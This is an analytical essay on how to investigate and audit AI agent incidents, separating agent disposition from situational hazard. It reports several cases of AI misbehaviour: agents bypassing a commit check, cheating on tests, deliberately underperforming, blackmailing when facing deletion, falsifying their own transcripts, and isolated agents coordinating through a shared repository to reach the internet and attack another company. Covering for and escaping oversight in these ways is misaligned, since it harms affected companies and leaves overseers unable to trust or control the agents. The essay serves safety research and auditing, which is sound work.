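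Neither company has publicly described an alert that gives separate estimates for the situation and the agent. Customers may find it hardest to separate the two. OpenAI does not routinely send flagged cases from the external deployments it monitors to its own human reviewers. Where the system supports automatic intervention, it can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. A customer knows what is in its own environment but usually cannot see how the same version of the agent behaves elsewhere. OpenAI could compare deployments but probably knows much less about the hazards in each one, so it and the customer would have to share records to work out which of them should act.

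## Investigating a flagged incident

Once an operator has contained an incident, someone has to find out why the agent acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an agent caught deleting the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them would be enough. If the agent was trying to escape monitoring, it would probably get around the filter too, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

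The post calls this kind of inquiry model forensics. The paper behind it, *Model Incrimination*, uses six test environments in which models do something suspicious. The investigator first reads the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then changes the environment to test them. Researchers at DeepMind had used a similar second step in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), where they explained the behaviour of simple agents in small grid worlds by manipulating the world and the agents' actions. They could simulate everything in those worlds, whereas someone investigating a deployed agent has to work with whatever the operator saved.

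### Mistake and misalignment

The post defines a harmful action as misalignment if the AI system knew that it violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway. The action is a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. This distinction concerns what the agent knew at the time, while disposition and situation concern how often the agent does such things and where. The two distinctions can combine in any way, as these invented examples show:

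| | Across many situations | In one setting only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | An agent assumes that any payment that returns an error has failed, and pays again. | An agent misreads one badly worded instruction as permission to delete old backups. |
| Misalignment | An agent takes forbidden shortcuts whenever the permitted route is tedious. | An agent knowingly breaks the rules in puzzles but follows them in office work. |

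Even if a double payment was a mistake, the agent will repeat it wherever errors are ambiguous. A clearer instruction could fix this, but it would probably do little for an agent that takes shortcuts, because that agent already knows the rule.

It isn't always clear what it means for a language model to know something. According to the post, one part of a model may drive an action while another part represents the action as wrong. The post therefore treats a motivation as a simple factor that helps to explain the model's behaviour across various contexts. On this definition, evidence for a motivation is also partly evidence for a disposition, and a single incident isn't enough to establish either one.

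Violations an agent commits knowingly also differ in whether the agent discloses them. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models worked on coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Kimi K3 broke the specification to pass the test in 83 of 120 episodes, but in 70 of those it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 episodes by writing code that treated the contradictory test as a special case. Kimi's 70 disclosed violations count as misalignment under the definition above, since the model plainly knew about the conflict. An operator would still find them much easier to deal with than hidden ones, so an investigator should record whether the agent disclosed what it did.

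### Preserving the episode

The team needs to save the evidence before it repairs anything. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the full message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. Even these may not be enough to repeat the episode, because the agent may have used live websites or services that have since changed. A language model could simulate the missing replies, but a difference in the agent's behaviour could then come from the simulation.

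*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers also keep system documentation, information about the agent's tools, and a way to give investigators access to the system. It notes that existing incident databases are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. Someone who has only the public record of a successful prompt injection often can't learn why it worked.

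The agent should not be able to edit the evidence. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. In the falsified parts, the recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. A team can detect this by comparing transcripts with network logs or other records that the agent can't alter.

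### Listing rival explanations

Ezell and colleagues offer a useful checklist for the next step. They adapt it from methods for investigating accidents in aviation and other industries, where an accident has a chain of causes running from an organisation's practices to one person's error. Their framework has three kinds of cause, which the next table applies to the PocketOS deletion:

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible causes at PocketOS |
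|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools) | Training that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, or instructions that did not tell the agent when to ask |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | A blocked credential and a token with far more power than the job required |
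| Cognitive errors | Flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts | The agent may have believed that its call affected only the staging environment |

Ezell and colleagues define system factors as aspects of the agent that stay the same across contexts, so these are roughly the sources of a standing disposition. Contextual factors include situational hazards. Cognitive errors are closest to the incident, but they arise from system and contextual factors. "The agent misread the task" is therefore incomplete as an explanation until someone finds out whether the task was confusing or this agent often misreads tasks. Ezell and colleagues accept that the categories can overlap, and advise analysts to choose the one that best points to a remedy.

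The agent's written reasoning often suggests explanations that nobody would have guessed. In one of the post's ten cases, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after researchers gave it defamatory material about Anthropic. This looked like deception to protect its developer, but further investigation suggested that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, which it was trained to ignore. In another, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test, often after interpreting a document about what would happen if it scored too well as an instruction to underperform.

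The post's ten cases were all chosen to show that alarming incidents can have benign explanations. They give investigators good reason to look for such explanations, but they don't show how often alarming incidents are innocent. According to the post, a competent misaligned model would probably act where it could plausibly claim to have made a mistake, so a benign explanation still needs testing even if it fits the incident.

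An agent's own account of its behavior can also suggest hypotheses, but it is weak evidence for any of them. The researchers Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company whose files showed that its main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model often added a warning to the email and gave several reasons at once, but the reason it cited most often was not the one that experiments found to matter most. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, models' stated willingness to take shortcuts was almost unrelated to how often they cheated (a rank correlation of 0.08 across 21 combinations of model and pressure).

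### Deriving predictions: the case of Kimi K2 Thinking

Each explanation should predict something that its rivals do not. The clearest example in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* involves Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data) to a software library, then commit a small file. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or bypass the check, which the instructions did not allow. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

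The model's reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. This suggested laziness, but the model might also have thought that it was not supposed to touch the old errors. The researchers tested these explanations and then looked for signs of misalignment:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids tedious work | With fewer errors to fix, it will use the workaround less often | The rate fell smoothly |
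| The model thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the case as an outsider, it will sometimes say so | It never did |
| The model knows that the developer would disapprove | After a workaround, it will more often choose a narrow review that would miss it | It did not |

The researchers conclude that the laziness is real and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment. The first result is good evidence of laziness, because it is hard to see why a misunderstanding about old errors would fade as the number of errors fell. The second is a little weaker, because a model that gives the right answer as an outsider could have given it during the task but may not have considered the question while working.

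The third result is the most open to doubt. The researchers list several reasons why the test might have missed a misaligned model. The model may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it. The last possibility is more plausible because Kimi K3 knowingly broke a specification and usually said so. The lack of a cover-up is therefore evidence against concealment, but only weak evidence that the model did not know it was doing wrong.

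Small numbers can also hide an effect. At a 13% workaround rate, 100 runs would give 13 workarounds to compare with 87 legitimate runs. If the model chose the narrow review 30% of the time in both groups, chance could produce anywhere from one to seven narrow choices among the 13. A team should keep running the test until it has enough workarounds to compare, and should also try it on a model known to hide its work. If the test doesn't detect the hiding in that model, a negative result for Kimi is very weak evidence that Kimi doesn't hide its work.

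The 13% rate describes one version in one task, so it does not yet establish a standing disposition to avoid tedious work.

### Re-running with one feature changed

Aditya and Gerson's study of the investment email used counterfactual re-runs to test what led Kimi K2.5 to disclose the surveillance, which it did in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the model never added such a warning. Removing only the ethical content cut the rate to 35%, a drop roughly three times as large as that from any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several motives together.

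The order of the changes mattered. Moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but lowered the rate once the researchers had removed several stronger motives. Testing only single changes would have wrongly ruled out the country as a factor. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords, so a general wish to expose wrongdoing can't fully explain this behavior. DeepSeek V3.2 never disclosed anything in the original set-up, so disclosure depends on the interaction between the agent and the situation.

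Two other problems are common. An intervention may be incomplete, for example if a threat is removed from the system prompt but remains in an email. It may also change more than the investigator intended. The post describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by copying the answers to sample problems into its solution. The model stopped cheating when the software made it write down after each turn whether it risked doing this. The post interprets this as a sign of poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. But a model that was cheating deliberately might also have stopped, because the repeated question could have signalled that someone disapproved of copying answers or was checking for it.

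When an episode is long, the team first has to find where it went wrong. It can do this by restarting the agent many times from each of several points in the recorded history. Suppose an agent deleted a database at step 64. If 5% of runs from the beginning end in a deletion, 6% from step 32 and 70% from step 48, the decisive event lies between steps 32 and 48. Restarting from step 40 narrows the search further. The team can then read the remaining steps closely and choose a feature to change, such as an error message that arrived at step 44.

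Software can do some of this work. In Anthropic's CHIVE pipeline, an AI investigator edits prompts to test explanations of a model's behaviour and measures each edit over 30 responses. If the behaviour occurs in about half of responses, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points between 30 responses before an edit and 30 after it could easily be chance. The team should also use new runs to retest the edit that had the largest effect because, as with a scenario chosen for its high rate, chance may have inflated the first result.

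### What an altered prompt excuses

The best-known example of a re-run is an experiment by Hopman and colleagues, reported in the post, in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and had an opportunity to blackmail someone. The model used blackmail in 86% of runs when the prompt also told it to analyse its situation and what that meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, it did so in 18% of runs.

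The instruction multiplied the odds of blackmail by about 28, so the 86% figure is weak evidence of how the model would behave under an ordinary prompt. This effect also weakens the claim that the model acted from a strong wish to survive. The post also cites a study by Macar and colleagues in which sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

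The remaining 18% would still be alarming for any agent with access to private email, and the instruction did not ask for blackmail. A company might include a similar instruction because it wants an agent to plan ahead, and a model that responds this strongly would then be dangerous in its product. Testing other models on the same two prompts would show whether the sensitivity is peculiar to Opus 4.1. If most of them also rise from about 20% to about 90%, the instruction is a hazard for agents in general, but if they stay near zero, the problem lies mainly in this version.

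These figures are for an old model. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but its researchers have kept finding other concerning behaviour in new simulated deployments. Improvement in one scenario therefore does not prove that the wider disposition has changed.

### Testing how widely the behaviour appears

A team that knows why an agent misbehaved once still has to find out where else it would do so. Large factorial studies test many features at once, but an investigator can start by varying the incident. The post suggests looking first for the most harmful conditions in which the behaviour still appears. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, often cheated flagrantly at puzzles, and instructions rarely stopped it. When the researchers had it play against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. They would have been more worried if it had continued,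 because the model would then have been cheating a person.

At a minimum, it helps to run the same version of the agent on related tasks and other versions on the original task. Neither comparison shows how often such incidents happen in ordinary use, because the investigator started with a case that had already gone wrong.

### Stating what remains undecided

An incident report should list the explanations that have not been ruled out and describe an experiment that could distinguish between them. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it would be fair to conclude that the model avoids tedious work in this task, that the evidence points against a misunderstanding, and that nobody knows whether the model recognised that the developer would disapprove. The report could add that a test with a clearer way to hide the shortcut might show whether it did.

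A failed prediction deserves less weight than a successful one unless the test has caught a comparable case before. *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments, because nobody can check the true reason for a model's action. Experiments that share a weakness, such as an obviously artificial setting, do not count as independent.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is the best-documented incident to which this procedure applies. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes much of the activity to an internal research model and says that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents meant to be isolated from one another. Many of those that began looking for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible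 tasks. They found they could leave messages in a shared repository of software packages, and some later used it to reach the internet.

The evidence bears on both causes:

| Evidence | Bears mainly on | Why it isn't decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Many of the agents had impossible tasks | Situation | An agent can report that a task is impossible |
| The repository let isolated agents communicate | Situation | Communicating does not require attacking another company |
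| The safeguards and system prompts used in OpenAI's products were absent | Situation | A safeguard can block an action without changing the tendency to attempt it |
| Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in | Disposition | They had read one another's messages |
| Agents had behaved similarly in training since May | Disposition | They had access to the same repository |
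| The internal model drove most of the attack | Disposition | A comparison needs the number of agents running on each model |

The early explanations were too generous to the agents. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were looking for answers to a test in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have considered this cheating. A month later, METR's report found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was out of scope, which is misalignment by the definition above. METR also found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

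The agents were mistaken about the scorer, however. They had already worked out how to produce codes that would earn a passing score, but they didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented any such check. This false belief led the agents to do months' worth of ingenious but unnecessary work in a few days. The attack itself was not a mistake, because the agents correctly believed that nobody had authorised it.

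The numbers of agents involved in an incident aren't a reliable measure of disposition. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the roughly 1,200 that used the message board were 4% of them, but the other 96% didn't necessarily behave well. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help, and many may never have found the board. About 58% of the agents that used it joined the attack, and METR says that nearly all the agents active there at the time took part, but the agents' influence on one another inflated that figure. METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it doesn't show what the others did when they met the same obstacles.

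The events in May are more informative because they show that the behaviour was not confined to security tests, in which an agent might think it was supposed to break in. On 8 May, an agent doing a spreadsheet task could not reach the files it needed and tried to break through the repository to get them. Four days later, another agent left a note in the repository asking other agents for a missing file. By the end of the month, agents had reached the internet. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

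These episodes also suggest how a dangerous situation might have produced a risk-prone agent. According to OpenAI's report, the agents that set up the July message board had been trained during the period when an earlier board and unintended internet access were available. If using them helped agents complete tasks, training may have rewarded that use and made it more likely in later versions. OpenAI could test this by giving copies of the model from before and after that period the same impossible tasks in the same isolated environment. If only the later copies look for other agents, training is the likely cause. Both versions should also attempt solvable tasks, to show how much of the behaviour depends on being stuck.

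The Decoder reports that METR called for independent investigations of such questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR's own investigation could not answer them. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, the training incidents were outside their scope, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

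### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In Anthropic's incidents, the organisers had misconfigured the security exercises. This is evidence that the situation was dangerous, since a properly isolated exercise would have had no real systems within reach. Anthropic's later re-runs are the best evidence about the models' dispositions. They recreated the same conditions for every model, so the difference between Claude Mythos 5's 80% rate of harmful action and the newer models' 30% comes from the models. Mythos 5's odds of taking the harmful action were about nine times those of the newer models.

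It is harder to decide whether the models made a mistake. If they believed their own reasoning that they were in a simulation, the breaches were mistakes. But Anthropic later found bias in that reasoning, and a model that regularly persuades itself that its targets are unreal has a dangerous disposition even if each mistake is sincere.

A team could test the rival explanations by showing the models unmistakable evidence that a system belongs to a real company. If the models were simply misinformed, they should stop. If they explain the evidence away, the bias is part of the problem. If they acknowledge that the system is real and continue, their belief that they were in a simulation was never the main reason for their actions. The team could run this test safely in a sealed copy of the exercise, although the result would be hard to interpret if a model correctly recognised the copy as artificial.

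### AISI's live-internet runs

AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs with live internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. How strongly this suggests that Mythos 5 is the more risk-prone model depends on how many runs each model had. If Mythos 5 had 109 runs and Sol had 13, both would have taken about 0.16 unsanctioned actions per run. If each had 61 runs, Mythos 5's rate would be 8.5 times Sol's.

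The 19 actions also occurred in only 10 runs. If each run used one model, Sol's two actions came from one or two runs and Mythos 5's 17 came from eight or nine. Suppose again that each model had 61 runs. If the 19 actions were independent, a split as uneven as 17 to 2 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. An 8-to-2 split in affected runs would occur by chance about once in 10 times, so it would be much weaker evidence that the models differ.

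If most of those 10 runs involved the same task, that task may have contained a hazard, such as an obstacle the agent could get past only by exceeding its permissions. Running the affected tasks repeatedly with both models would help distinguish such a hazard from a disposition of Mythos 5.

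## Reporting disposition and hazard in an audit

An investigation explains one past incident, but people who commission an audit usually want to know what an agent will do next, often in an environment the auditor has never seen. Testing the agent provides only part of the answer.

An auditor can certify how often a stated version did harm in stated kinds of situation, and how it compared with other versions in the same situations. Another company can rely on these findings if it runs the same version in the same kinds of situation. The expected number of harmful acts also depends on the deployment, because exposure differs between deployments. The size of the damage, the chance of undoing it and the speed of the monitor's response depend on the deployment too. Tests of the agent therefore cannot support a certificate that calls it "safe for work with customer data" unless the certificate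 also names the deployment.

The agent's configuration matters too, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.) OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes easy. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to get the user's approval:

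| Tasks with a misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's rate as a multiple of Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| With the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |

Users get the policy by default, so the second row is the relevant comparison for most of them. The policy more than halved Sol's rate but made little difference to Astra's. An audit that reported only the first row would exaggerate what a customer gains by switching models.

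### The minimum report

The next table shows the least that a report should contain, using an invented agent that did no harm in 3,000 tasks.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent version and configuration | Version 5.0 of the model, with the system prompt, tools and sampling settings of 1 November. Memory emptied before each task. |
| Situations covered | Maintenance of staging and production databases. A task is hazardous if the agent can reach a credential that allows deletion. |
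| Exposure | 2,970 ordinary tasks and 30 hazardous ones |
| Harmful acts, with 95% upper bounds | Ordinary: none, bound 0.1%. Hazardous: none, bound 9.5%. |
| Detection | A monitor, plus human review of a random sample of unflagged tasks |
| Changes that void the finding | New weights, an edited system prompt, a new tool, or memory kept between tasks |

If the mix of tasks changed, only the overall rate would become invalid. The separate rates would still apply, and a reader could reweight them to get an overall rate for the new mix.

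When harm did occur, the report should give a two-sided interval for each kind of situation. According to OpenAI's card, Astra went out of scope in AISI's simulated security tests in 60 of 499 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 15%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%, with an interval of 0.05% to 1.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Pooling the runs would give 6%, which doesn't describe the agent under either set of instructions. AISI's own figure of 29.2%, published on 28 September, must count different runs or different acts, so a report also needs to define what it counted.

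### What a clean record establishes

If each task has a probability *p* of a harmful act, the chance of no harmful acts in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

The bound is 0.1% for all 3,000 tasks and 9.5% for the 30 hazardous ones. The other 2,970 don't show what the agent does in hazardous situations.

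An agent that never does harm in ordinary situations but does so in 5% of hazardous ones has a 21% chance of producing this clean record. If only 1% of its tasks are hazardous, its overall rate of harm is 0.05%, well within the bound. If a customer gives it work in which half the tasks are hazardous, it will commit about 25 harmful acts per 1,000 tasks. For that mix, the clean record only bounds the rate at about 4.8%. To bring the bound for hazardous situations below 1%, the auditor needs 299 hazardous tasks without a harmful act, and adding ordinary tasks does not reduce that number.

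"With 95% confidence" means if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. That chance also depends on how risky such agents usually are.

The formula allows tasks to differ in risk and then bounds their average, but it requires the outcomes to be independent. If the 30 hazardous tasks are three scenarios run ten times each, and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the auditor has only three independent results and the bound rises to 63%. Most real test sets fall between these extremes, so a report should give the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs.

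The bound is also weaker when the monitor misses harmful acts. If it catches 80% of them, the bound for hazardous situations is 11.9% rather than 9.5%. The auditor also has to choose the period before looking at the results. If a company starts counting just after its latest incident, it has selected a period with no incidents, and the formula doesn't apply unless the company changed the agent at that point and is making a claim only about the new version.

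OpenAI's card includes several tests in which Astra never showed the unwanted behavior. In one, a second model refused permission for a command, and Sol retried or bypassed the refusal in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. In another, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard security problems and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the easier target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

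The second test involved only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that it provides limited evidence about other tasks. The number of runs doesn't help much with this problem. If each service counted as one random draw from all the infrastructure an agent might encounter, two clean results would still leave an upper bound of 78% on the share of services that Astra would attack. This assumption is extreme, because Astra's restraint towards one service is presumably some evidence of how it would treat the next, but nobody knows how much.

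OpenAI describes Astra less carefully in its public summaries than in its card. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page, calls Astra the company's most aligned model and cites a test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The corresponding paragraph of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions no limitations. Since many customers will read only a summary, an auditor should state the bound and the situations covered in the same sentence as the 0% result.

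### Models that recognise tests

All these bounds assume that an agent behaves in deployment as it does in the test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

OpenAI checked whether models showed awareness of being tested in its simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. For each task, it kept the earlier part of a real session and had the model under test write a new final turn. Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Among tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, similar to the 53% for all tasks. Astra's advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on awareness that the models expressed in writing.

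Recognition was much more common in tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage. At one reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

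The trend continued in the next released version. OpenAI's card for it, from November 2026, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

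An auditor could exclude runs in which the model mentions a test. With 300 clean hazardous runs, the bound is about 1%. If the model mentions a test in 41% of them, excluding those leaves 177 runs and raises the bound to 1.7%. But this misses runs in which the model recognizes a test without writing it down, and OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The remaining tasks may also be unrepresentative.

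It is also hard to tell whether recognizing a test changed what the model did. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases where a model seems to act on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the result. A second language model judges this by reading the first model's written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that this method cannot establish what caused the behavior. An auditor could test this better with matched worlds, by running two copies of the same task, one with an obviously artificial detail and one without, and comparing the rates of harm.

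In AISI's supply-chain tests, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets. But the Claude models in Anthropic's misconfigured exercises concluded that real systems were simulated, so a model that attacks only when it believes its targets are fake may still attack real ones.

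### Scenarios chosen because they cause trouble

Developers often build tests from cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI says the error rates from several of its evaluations do not represent ordinary use. It says one of these, in which an agent finds a message board with improper instructions, was repeatedly revised to elicit the behaviour. Auditors cannot use such rates to estimate how many incidents to expect, because that would be a form of the circular analysis described earlier.

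Selection can also distort a comparison between versions. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 10% of prompts at random, and a team keeps only the prompts that the old model failed. If the team reports the old model's original answers, the old model will score 0% and the new one 90%, although they are equally good. Rerunning the old model would remove this effect of chance, but not the effect of searching for that model's particular weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges the problem for one set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) that attackers had designed to defeat earlier models, and says those models' lower scores on it are to be expected.

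A fair comparison of two models needs scenarios chosen without looking at either model's results, or an equal search for each model's weaknesses. OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks comes closer to meeting this standard because it starts from past work. But OpenAI advises using it mainly to judge risk in the company's internal deployment, since customers' work may differ.

### Updates to the agent

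A finding about disposition applies to the version the auditor tested. New weights require new tests. Edits to the prompt, tools or memory can matter as much, as the confirmation policy did for Sol, and customers can make these edits without telling the developer.

OpenAI publishes new safety reports for some updates. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two existing models and includes sections on respecting refusals and warnings. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a new variant, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes the test with the planted target. OpenAI also added an appendix to Astra's card for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. This was sensible even though the model was the same, because an always-on agent can encounter situations that an agent working on a single request never would.

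The tests also change. OpenAI revised some of its alignment evaluations in September and reported new results for Astra on the revised versions. An auditor who compares a new agent's score on the new test with an old agent's score on the old test cannot tell whether a difference comes from the agents or the tests.

Repeating a whole audit after every edit would be too expensive. A reasonable compromise is to keep a standing set of several hundred varied hazardous tasks, run it after each change to the weights, prompt, tools or memory, and treat the old finding as suspended until the results are in. The auditor should keep the set private and regularly replace part of it so that developers do not end up training on it.

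The monitor also needs retesting when the agent is upgraded. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a "model swap discontinuity", in which a company upgrades an agent overnight but keeps the monitor it calibrated on the old one. The alert rate may then fall because the new agent is safer, or because the monitor no longer detects what the agent does wrong.

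### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's story, the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it exceeded its authorised scope by continuing without permission and sometimes using external tools when this might be unsafe.

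This is mainly a finding about disposition, since OpenAI was comparing two versions. But the public accounts give no rates and no description of the situations, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the two evaluations. So an outsider can't tell whether the model exceeded its scope everywhere or only where instructions were vague. In AISI's tests, clearer instructions reduced GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope rate from 12% to 0.4%. If they had a similar effect on GPT-6.1 Astra, some customers might have been able to use it safely.

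The decision also depended on where the model would run. In LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says development should be safe inside the company too, but models for users have to meet "an extremely high bar". OpenAI can isolate its own test environments, but it has little control over the credentials and permissions in its customers' systems. Withholding a risk-prone version from general release is reasonable when nobody can predict what hazards it will meet.

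Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor. An agent that stops at every obstacle would rarely exceed its scope but would be almost useless, so an audit should report how many legitimate tasks the agent completed as well as its violations.

The decision to pause GPT-6.1 Astra's release came eight days after an OpenAI model in training had reached the internet. The two events are unrelated, though the timing made them easy to connect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports OpenAI's statement that the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident does not belong in GPT-6.1 Astra's record.

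OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had by then resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access removes a hazard and would protect against any model, whatever its disposition. On the new version's disposition, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

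Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. The problem may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have weighed it differently. Without GPT-6.1's rates and a threshold fixed in advance, nobody outside the company can tell which.

### Reporting duties

Current legal duties mostly concern what developers plan to do. According to Carlucci and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has developers evaluate and mitigate systemic risks. They find that neither defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight, and that current regulation does not generally require figures on how well controls work in practice. A developer can therefore meet the requirement with a published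 framework that reports neither the agent's rate of harm nor the hazards in a deployment.

The same study searched the public record for who is responsible for each duty and found no named person or team in charge of incident reporting, pausing or restricting a deployment, access policy, or catastrophic risk assessments and their quarterly summaries. The assessments and summaries correspond to legal obligations, so outsiders should be able to verify them. Carlucci and colleagues accept that companies may have assigned these duties internally without disclosing it.

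Incident reports, like alert counts, mean little unless they also state how many tasks the agent performed and in what situations. A tally of control incidents under the voluntary US practices of October 2026 would also leave out an agent's susceptibility to planted text. A useful report would give the agent's version and configuration, the hazard, and how often that version had encountered similar hazards without causing harm.

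No single organisation has all of this information. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. It would be practical for the developer to sign the part of an audit that describes the agent, and the deployer the part that covers exposure, permissions and monitoring. Some of those details would help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing only aggregated or redacted figures and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence.

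### Model evaluation and systems-safety analysis

Most evidence in a system card comes from evaluations of the model. These evaluations can compare versions under identical conditions and find a dangerous tendency before anyone outside the company encounters it. OpenAI ran many of its alignment tests without its usual safeguards. That is appropriate for measuring disposition, but those tests don't show whether the company would notice and stop a harmful act.

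Systems-safety analysis addresses that question. It comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can happen even when no single component has failed. Carlucci and colleagues applied three of its methods to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent. They based the company on public documents.

The first method, STECA, treats published safety frameworks as a design and checks it for gaps. This revealed that someone had authority to expand a deployment before an audit but nobody had matching authority to shrink it. The second, STPA, identifies ways a control could be used unsafely. For example, staff might stop an agent too late because the alert was delayed or the decision needed several approvals. In the September incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised an alert quickly, but Mint reports that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours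 later, a delay that a test of the model could not have revealed.

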